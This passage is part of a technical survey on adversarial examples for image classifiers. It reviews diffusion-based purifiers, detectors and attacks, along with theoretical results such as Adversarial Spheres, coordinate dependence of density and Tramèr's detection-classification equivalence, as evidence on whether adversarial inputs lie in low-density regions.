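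A weak attack explains these numbers at least as well. The classifier was a standard network that gets roughly 4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images wrong, so with α = 1 the attack caused about as many errors as leaving the images unaltered. Leaving them unaltered would also have reduced the AUC to 0.5, since the detector can't tell an unaltered image from other clean ones. An attack that put so much weight on evading the detector should have found images at least as hard to detect as the originals. The paper's standard setting was five steps, each moving nearly every pixel value by 0.8 levels, which leaves little room for fine adjustment. Gao and colleagues' test of their batch detector had a similar flaw.

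### Re-evaluating diffusion purifiers

Researchers have tested purifiers more thoroughly than EPS-AD. The best-known purifier, DiffPure, adds a fixed amount of noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. GDMP works similarly but steers the result to stay close to the input. Computing the exact gradient of such a system requires backpropagating through every denoising step, which takes more memory than most graphics cards have. Developers therefore tested their purifiers with approximate gradients.

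Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found a better approximation. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in a few large steps as in many small ones. The attacker can build a shortened copy of the purifier, compute its gradient directly, and use that gradient against the full version. Because the noise is random, the attack averages the gradient over 20 runs before each of its 200 steps. The table shows accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8, in per cent:

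| Purifier | Earlier kind of attack | Lee and Kim's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | 66.9 | 33.5 |
| DiffPure | 74.4 | 46.8 |
| GDMP | 75.6 | 24.1 |

AutoAttack, the standard combination of attacks, also made DiffPure look more robust than it was. Even with the better gradients, DiffPure's accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points higher than under PGD.

These purifiers still do better than PixelDefend, whose accuracy fell to 9% at the same budget. DiffPure's 47% matches what Uesato and colleagues measured for a classifier trained on attacked images, although the classifiers and attacks differed.

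EPS-AD should be easier to attack than a purifier. A purifier feeds the output of each denoising step into the next, whereas EPS-AD runs the network separately on each noisy copy. The attacker can compute the 20 or 50 gradients one at a time and add them up, so memory and vanishing gradients should not be much of an obstacle. Zhou and colleagues call EPS-AD vulnerable to attacks based on diffusion models, but they cite earlier attacks as support and did not test the claim themselves.

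### Setting the noise for each image

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, combined the two lines of work. DiffPure runs 100 noise steps on every image, which is too many for some and too few for others. In one of their examples, the classifier took a purified dog for a frog after 100 steps but recognised it after 60. They also found that score norms rise steadily with the size of an attack, from ε = 0 to ε = 8. Their method, SSNI, therefore sets the number of noise steps from the norm of the average score:

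t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp(−(‖S(x)‖ − m) / c))

Here t* is the usual number of steps, m is the average norm of 5,000 clean images, and c controls how sharply the number of steps rises with the norm. The constant b lets heavily altered images get more than t* steps. With b = 0 and t* = 100, an image with an average norm gets 50 steps, and one with a much larger norm gets nearly 100.

Sun and colleagues tested SSNI with attacks that took the whole system into account, including the choice of noise. GNS is a purifier that Lee and Kim designed. The accuracies are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, in per cent:

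| Purifier | Clean, without SSNI | Clean, with SSNI | Attacked, without SSNI | Attacked, with SSNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.7 | 93.3 | 48.0 | 48.6 |
| GDMP | 92.5 | 94.1 | 36.7 | 41.0 |
| GNS | 90.1 | 93.6 | 56.1 | 56.5 |

Clean images clearly benefit. For attacked images, the gains for DiffPure and GNS are about as small as the variation between repeated runs. GDMP gains more, but its accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 4 rose only from 0.4% to 5.2%. The score norm helps avoid adding unnecessary noise to clean images, but it gives little extra protection against an attacker who knows how the system uses it.

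### Attacks made with diffusion models

An attacker can also use a diffusion model, which challenges the low-density hypothesis more directly. The images in the earlier experiments were photographs plus a pattern that no generative model had produced. If the attacker instead samples an image from a model of natural images, the image may have an ordinary density.

Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, start from random noise and let a diffusion model turn it into an image of, say, a frog. After each denoising step they push the image slightly towards the wrong label:

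x̃ = x̄ + σ² · a · ∇ log p(truck | x̄)

x̄ is the partly denoised image, the gradient comes from the classifier under attack, σ² is the noise variance of that step, and a sets the strength of the push. The next denoising step makes the result look natural again and removes some of the push, so the attack depends on what survives. The attacker can also blend in parts of a real photograph to control what the image shows.

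The attack fooled a ResNet-50 97.6% of the time. The same images fooled nine other classifiers 51% of the time on average, compared with 24% for PGD. Adversarial examples in the strict sense stay close to an original image, but these images have no original, so researchers call them unrestricted adversarial examples. The classifier's answer counts as an error only if people still see a frog, which is harder to guarantee than when each pixel may change by only a few levels.

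Other diffusion attacks start from a given photograph. They commonly run the diffusion process partway towards noise and then back, with a small attack before each denoising step. Each round moves the image towards the wrong label and then towards higher density, much like the joint attack of Yoon and colleagues. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) compares several methods on twelve ImageNet pictures. Some replaced large parts of the content or left visible artefacts. DiffAttack and Latent-NES kept the content and layout, and Latent-NES changed only fine textures.

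*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) suggests why ordinary attacks might produce images in low-density regions. It describes an attack as sampling from the overlap of two distributions, one concentrated on images that the classifier labels as the attacker wants and the other on images close to the original. When the original is a single photograph, the overlap is small, and the paper argues that images drawn from it tend to be of lower quality because high-quality images are rare in low-density regions. Attacking a whole concept instead of one photograph widens the overlap. On this account, attacks end up in low density because they have to stay near one particular image, and an attacker who is free to choose the image can avoid this.

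None of this measures density, and a natural appearance is only weak evidence of high density. A convincing picture of a frog may still contain a faint pattern that makes it thousands of bits less likely. A direct test would compute the likelihoods or average scores of diffusion-made attacks and rank them against clean images. The clean images should include some that the same diffusion model generated without the attack. Otherwise the detector might only be recognising generated images rather than attacks.

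### Moved or removed?

On the present evidence, better density models make it much harder to succeed with an attack that ignores the detector, but they remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to it. With help from training on attacked images, EPS-AD detects changes of a single level per pixel value, which would barely affect a likelihood test in the rough model from the earlier sections. Adaptive attacks have been more successful. The joint attack evaded the score norm in the paper that introduced it, and attacks with better gradients lowered the purifiers' accuracy by between 27 and 52 percentage points. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested EPS-AD against a comparable attack.

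A more accurate generative model could close only part of the gap. It would flag images that now get a high density by mistake, but not images that really are probable and that the classifier still mislabels. Only a better classifier would correct those errors.

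## What can be proved about density and detection

A proof can cover every classifier or every attack at once, whereas an experiment can show that one detector fails against one attack. But a proof needs exact assumptions, and nobody can write down the distribution of natural photographs, so researchers often prove results about artificial data whose density they know.

### Errors on two spheres

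Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the low-density hypothesis in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known as *Adversarial Spheres*. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space that lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. All points on the same sphere have the same density.

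They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, then tested it on 20 million more and found no errors. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that puts the point back on its sphere after every step. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. When inputs had fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

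An attacked point stays on its sphere, so its correct label and true density don't change. The low-density hypothesis is therefore false for this dataset, and a test based on the true density would give the attacked point the same p-value as the original.

A simpler network shows how a classifier can have errors near most points and still almost never fail on random ones. It places a point on the inner sphere if

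α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1

where the z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation and the α's depend on the trained weights. The network is perfect if every α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, more than 300 of the 500 α's were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was at most 1 in 100 billion. In a random point, the α's that are too large and those that are too small average out. An attacker can shift the point along the axes where they don't. With 50 million training points, the same network got every α right and had no adversarial examples at all.

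Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for any classifier on these spheres. If it mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, then

average distance to the nearest error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

A normally distributed variable has probability μ of being more than Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) standard deviations above its mean. The proof starts from an older geometric result that, for a given μ, the errors are farthest from the other points on average when they form a cap, the piece of a sphere cut off by a plane. Each coordinate of a random point roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√n, so a cap containing a share μ of the points begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n above the equator. Most points lie close to the equator, so this height is also roughly their distance from the cap.

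The table gives the limit for a sphere of radius 1:

| Error rate | 500 dimensions | 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.104 | 0.042 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.166 | 0.067 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.233 | 0.094 |

Making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the distance. The networks in the experiments came close to the limit despite their very different designs.

### Do photographs behave like spheres?

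The limit does not carry over to real images. Gilmer and colleagues showed this for MNIST by constructing a set that contains 1% of the digits, even though the average distance from a digit to the set is 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of about 1.3. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had an error rate of 1.4% and errors at an average distance of about 5.0, although the true distance is probably somewhat smaller. Adversarial training had made the errors more distant without making them rarer, which is hardly possible on a sphere under the theorem.

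The difference comes from the shape of the data. Points on a sphere vary equally in every direction, while MNIST digits vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most others. The constructed set lies far out along the direction of greatest variation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, also notes that real data may be closer to a structured manifold than to a uniform sphere.

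Fetaya and colleagues raise a different objection, that a trained model's density may fall under the attack even though the true density doesn't change. Suppose a generative classifier mislabels a point on the inner sphere because it gives the correct label too little density. The point's total density under the model is then low, and a detector can flag it. If the classifier instead gives the wrong label too much density, the total rises and the detector misses the error. The experiment used an ordinary classifier, so it didn't show which of these happens.

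This objection helps a defender only if the density model mistakenly assigns lower density to adversarial points than to other points. A perfect density model would give every point on a sphere the same density, so it would not detect the adversarial ones.

Fetaya and colleagues add that the spheres are an extreme case because the two classes never overlap. The true density of the "outer" label is zero on the inner sphere. If a generative classifier gives that label any density on part of the inner sphere, the KL divergence from the model to the data is infinite, so the model is very bad by that measure. They therefore asked whether a model that is close to the truth by every such measure would be safe.

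### A nearly perfect model that fails on half its inputs

To answer this, they constructed a distribution p and a model q of it. The data have d dimensions and two equally common classes. The core is a ball of radius 1, a thin shell surrounds it from radius 1 to 1 + Δ, and a separate outer region runs from radius 2 to 3.

| | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution p | Core with probability λ₁, otherwise shell | Core with probability λ₂, otherwise outer region |
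| Model q | Evenly over core and shell combined | Same as p |

Within each region the density is constant. The model makes a single mistake, which is to treat the core and the shell as one uniform ball for class 0. In high dimensions the core has almost none of that ball's volume. With d = 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image, and Δ = 0.01, its share is

(1 + Δ)^−d = 1.01^−3,072 ≈ 5 × 10^−14

Let λ₁ be 0.001 and λ₂ be 0.000001. Then the true odds are 1,000 to 1 that a point in the core belongs to class 0. But the model assigns the core only 5 × 10^−14 of class 0's probability, while correctly assigning it a millionth of class 1's. It therefore labels the core as class 1, by odds of about 19 million to 1.

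Class 0 points in the shell make up 49.95% of all inputs, and the model labels them correctly. An attacker can move any of them into the core by changing it by at most 0.01. The correct label is still class 0, but the model now assigns it to class 1 with near certainty. Two random points in the shell are about 1.4 apart, so the change is less than 1% of the usual distance. In relative terms, this is about as small as Carlini and Wagner's changes to CIFAR-10 images.

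The attack also raises the density under the model by a factor of about 19 million. In the shell, only class 0 contributes to q(x). In the core, class 0 contributes the same amount and class 1 adds much more. The attacked point is at least as likely as every clean input, so its one-sided p-value is 1.

The proof needs five inequalities. Here κ is the largest KL divergence allowed in either direction, set to 0.031 nats, and δ is the largest probability that the less likely label may have, set to 0.001:

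| What it ensures | Condition | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Core points really belong to class 0 | λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂) ≥ 1 − δ | 0.999001 ≥ 0.999 |
| The model confidently picks class 1 there | 1 / (1 + λ₂(1 + Δ)^d) ≤ δ | 0.00000005 ≤ 0.001 |
| KL(q‖p) is small | λ₁ < 1 − e^−κ | 0.001 < 0.0305 |
| The model underrates the core, as both KL bounds assume | λ₁ > (1 + Δ)^−d | 0.001 > 5 × 10^−14 |
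| KL(p‖q) is small | λ₁ < κ / (d · ln(1 + Δ)) | 0.001 < 0.00101 |

All five hold, and the bounds are loose. A direct calculation gives a KL(p‖q) of about 0.011 nats, or 0.016 bits, for a whole input. That is about 0.000005 bits per dimension. Papers usually report this measure to two or three decimal places, so no likelihood benchmark would reveal the flaw.

The divergence is so small because it weights the model's error at each point by how often clean data fall there. The model underestimates the density of class 0 in the core by a factor of about 19 billion, which adds about 24 nats per core point, but only one class 0 point in 1,000 lies there. An attacker can move every shell point into the core, however rarely clean inputs fall there. Fetaya and colleagues prove that the same construction works for any κ, δ and Δ above zero if the dimension is high enough.

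### What a two-sided test changes

These attacks, which Fetaya and colleagues call undetectable from the model's density, evade only a test for low density. An attacked point lies in the core, which contains only about 0.05% of clean inputs, so its density is unusually high. With a large calibration set, a two-sided test, such as one motivated by the idea of a typical set, would give it a p-value of around 0.001 and flag it at α = 0.01.

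A slightly worse model avoids this. With λ₁ = 0.02, about 1% of clean inputs lie in the core, and an attacked point has a two-sided p-value of about 0.02. KL(p‖q) is about 0.37 bits per input, or 0.0001 bits per dimension, still far too small to show up on a benchmark. At a fixed α, the two-sided test does limit the construction, because the core must contain at least α/2 of the clean inputs, but a model can meet this condition and still look almost perfect.

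The result shows that a density model isn't guaranteed to be safe merely because it is close to the true distribution on average. A guarantee would need a further assumption about the data or about where the model's errors are. Fetaya and colleagues stress that their example depends on the geometry of the data and not on any method of training. It is unknown whether photographs contain anything like the core. The success of the boundary attack against their own CIFAR-10 model is consistent with this possibility, but many other flaws could explain it.

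### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that low density would not identify anomalies even if a defender had the exact density of clean images, because density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data.

If an invertible function f turns x into z = f(x), no information is lost, but the density changes:

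density of z = density of x / |f′(x)|

The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f pushes them together. In several dimensions, the determinant from the formula for normalising flows replaces f′(x).

Take a single number x between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so that larger values are more common. The derivative of x² is 2x, so z = x² has density 2x/2x = 1 everywhere. The derivative of x⁴ is 4x³, so z = x⁴ has density 2x/4x³ = 1/(2x²), which is highest where the original density was lowest. The table shows what a one-sided test with α = 0.01 would do in each case, given the exact density and a very large calibration set:

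| Coordinate | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 | Inputs the test flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 | x below 0.1 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | None |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 | x above 0.995 |

The p-value is valid in all three rows. The test flags 1% of clean inputs in the first and third rows and none in the second, where all inputs tie. But if all attacks fall below x = 0.1, the test catches all of them in the first row and none in the other two. The ranking argument limits false alarms for any function the defender ranks by, and changing the coordinates changes that function.

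Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can produce any ranking at all. Let s(x) be the density that one would like each point to have, where s is continuous and stays above some positive number. It is enough to change the last coordinate:

z_D = ∫₀^{x_D} p(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt

The derivative of z_D with respect to x_D is p(x)/s(x), and dividing p(x) by this derivative leaves s(x). Re-encoding one of an image's 3,072 values can therefore turn the least likely images into the most likely ones. The typicality test has the same weakness because it also uses only the density.

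Fixing the overall distribution in advance, as flows do when they map images onto a bell curve, does not help. For any two points in two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct an invertible map that swaps their densities but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The map first stretches the region around the two points until the data are uniform there. It then rotates the inner part of that region half a turn about the midpoint between the points, with the rotation fading to zero further out, and finally undoes the stretching. A defender who knows only that the transformed data follow a bell curve therefore can't tell which of the two points is the anomaly.

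They also give an example with ordinary colours. About one pixel in 1,000 is white, one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, and the rest are spread over many shades close to black. A person would pick out the white pixels as unusual. But the white pixels are concentrated in a small range of colours, which gives them the same density as the near-black pixels. Only the dark grey has a lower density, so the test flags only that colour.

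### How much this matters for pixels

The standard pixel format is a natural choice because the attacker's budget is usually a limit on pixel changes, and nobody re-encodes images to confuse a density model. Density in pixel space could still work under the theorem, but any success must come from a fit between that format and the attacks, which only experiments can establish. Le Lan and Dinh note that the format itself results from many decisions about cameras, image processing and downsampling that were unrelated to detection.

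A PixelCNN that predicts one of 256 values gives each image a probability instead of a density, and relabelling the values doesn't change that probability. But the probability still depends on which values are used, because storing colours in coarser steps merges distinct images and adds up their probabilities. If the steps are coarser in some parts of the colour scale than in others, the ranking of images can change.

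The same problem arises in physics and other fields that use anomaly detection. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) describes a change of variables that makes the ordinary data closely match the anomalies, so flagging low-density points as anomalies fails.

The ratio of two densities doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Ren and colleagues' background model and Serrà and colleagues' comparison with a compressor both fit this pattern. But the defender has to choose the second density, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like, and an attacker's images need not match that guess.

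### Turning a detector into a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) makes no assumption about densities. Its theorem covers any detector, including one based on a likelihood, a score or a classifier's features.

He treats the classifier and the detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image x, for a budget ε, if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each image within ε of x. Because it must label x correctly, a system that rejects everything is not robust.

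From any such system, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects and is robust for a budget of ε/2. Given an image x̂, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the system on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and output the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

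Suppose the system is robust on x up to distance ε, and x̂ is an attacked version of x within ε/2 of it. The search in step 2 always finds an image, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. If the search finds a different accepted image x′, then x′ is within ε/2 of x̂ and so within ε of x. By robustness, the system must label x′ correctly. The new classifier therefore classifies x̂ correctly.

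Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, in which a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Similarly, if a detector robust at ε = 8 exists, then so does a classifier robust at ε = 4.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust for ε/2 can be turned into a detector for attacks within ε, which rejects any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. If an attacked image within ε of x passes this check with the wrong label, then the point halfway between the two also has the wrong label. That point is within ε/2 of x, which contradicts the classifier's robustness. The detector also rejects clean images near a border between classes.

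The constructed classifier would be useless in practice because step 2 may have to search about 2^9,700 images for a colour image of CIFAR-10 size and a limit of 4 levels per value. However, the construction needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that data limits current robust classifiers more than computing power does. Adversarially trained classifiers already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but make errors on new ones. He concludes that an implausibly good detector should arouse the same suspicion as an implausibly good classifier.

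### Checking published claims

To make the comparison, one needs the system's robust accuracy. Papers on detectors seldom report it, but it follows from other figures that

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's error rate)

The PixelCNN detector flagged 1% of clean images and missed 0.3% of ordinary PGD attacks at ε = 8. If the same detection rate held against every attack, combining the detector with a classifier that mislabels 8% of clean images, like the ResNet of Song and colleagues, would give a robust accuracy of at least 90.7%. That would imply a classifier with the same robust accuracy at ε = 4, where the best known result in 2021 without additional data was about 79%. This gap alone would have been a reason to doubt the detector, and Uesato and colleagues did reduce its detection rate to 0%.

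Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 implied a classifier well beyond the best one known. The table shows four whose weaknesses came up in earlier experiments. The last column gives the accuracy of the best classifier he could find at half the budget:

| Detector | Data and budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, 0.5 per pixel | At least 98% | 94% |
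| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 distance 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, 10 levels per value | At least 76% | 30% |
| Added noise | CIFAR-10, 8 levels per value | At least 66% | 79% |

The MNIST budgets are on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector in the last row adds random noise to the input and checks how much the classifier's outputs change. It passes the test, even though an attack designed for it had already cut its detection rate to 0%.

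Most of the 12 suspicious claims came from experiments with attackers who ignored the detector. One came from an adaptive attack on MNIST with an L2 budget of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget could replace one digit with another, so the attack in the experiment must have been weak.

The factor of two fits well for defences whose accuracy has been mathematically proved. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had a proven accuracy of 39% at ε = 4, and the best certified detector had 37% at ε = 8. At double those values of ε, the figures were 33% and 32%.

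The theorem requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, because the proof adds two steps of ε/2. It does not cover attacks that place a patch on the image, which researchers measure by the patch's size. It also does not show that robust detection is impossible. People can recognise slightly altered images, so robust classifiers presumably exist, and if they do, the converse theorem implies that robust detectors exist too.

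### When computing power is limited

The theorem shows what a detector could do in principle, but not what a real one can compute, because the search in step 2 is so slow. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) studies attackers and defenders with limited resources. The attacker may submit any input, not only slightly altered ones, but most of its inputs must both fool the defender and be indistinguishable from natural ones.

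One construction bears directly on the low-density hypothesis. It takes any classification task and attaches an encrypted bit to each input. The bit is always 0 in natural data, and the correct label flips if it is 1. An attacker who encrypts a random bit makes a defender's answer no better than a guess, since only someone with the secret key can read the bit. If the encryption is secure, no efficient detector can distinguish these inputs from natural ones.

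An input whose encrypted bit is 1 never occurs in the natural data, so its true probability is zero. The low-density hypothesis therefore holds for every input with a flipped label, but a likelihood test still fails because no feasible model can compute the probability. Photographs don't come with encrypted labels, so this isn't evidence about them. But it shows that an adversarial input can be improbable without a defender being able to find that out.

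Gluch and colleagues prove that for every learnable classification task and every size S of computation, there is either an attack of about size S that fools all defenders much smaller than √S, or a defence of about size S that withstands all attackers much smaller than √S. The theorem doesn't establish which case applies to natural images. An earlier version of the work, *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), proved that detecting bad inputs and answering them correctly are equivalent goals for classification under such limits on computation, but not for tasks with many correct answers, such as generating text.

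### Guarantees that remain possible

None of these theorems shows that detection must fail on natural images, and some detectors do come with guarantees. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, base theirs on the classifier's margin, the difference between its highest output and the next highest. To change the label, an attack has to cross a border between classes, where the margin is zero. If the attacked image is within ε of the original, it is also within ε of that border. A classifier whose outputs change by at most L per unit of distance can build up only a limited margin over such a short distance:

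margin of a successful attack ≤ c · L · ε

where c is a fixed constant. A detector that rejects every image with a margin this small catches every successful attack within the budget, no matter how the attacker made it. Knowing about the detector doesn't help.

The drawback is that the detector also rejects clean images. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and L2 perturbations of up to 0.5, one version rejected 93.6% of them. Adversarial training, which moves clean images further from the borders, lowered this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. For a larger network and perturbations of only up to 0.1, the detector rejected 3.6% of clean images and caught all the attacks in the experiment.

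For ordinary networks, any provable value of L is too large to be useful, so the detector estimates L near each image. The guarantee then covers only images for which the estimate is high enough. In CIFAR-10 experiments, the detector rejected every attack within the budget, but the proof covered only 62% to 82% of them.

Tramèr's theorem assumes a system that stays fixed while the attacker works. In *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023), the defender instead sees the unlabelled test images first and then trains a model for them, which also rejects images close to a border between classes. In theory, this combination can tolerate changes three times as large as training on the test images without rejection can, but only if the defender finds a suitable model, which isn't guaranteed. In experiments on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, robust accuracy was 73.9%, compared with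 66.6% for the best earlier defence. The defender has to train again for each new set of images. Like the margin detector, the method uses no density model.
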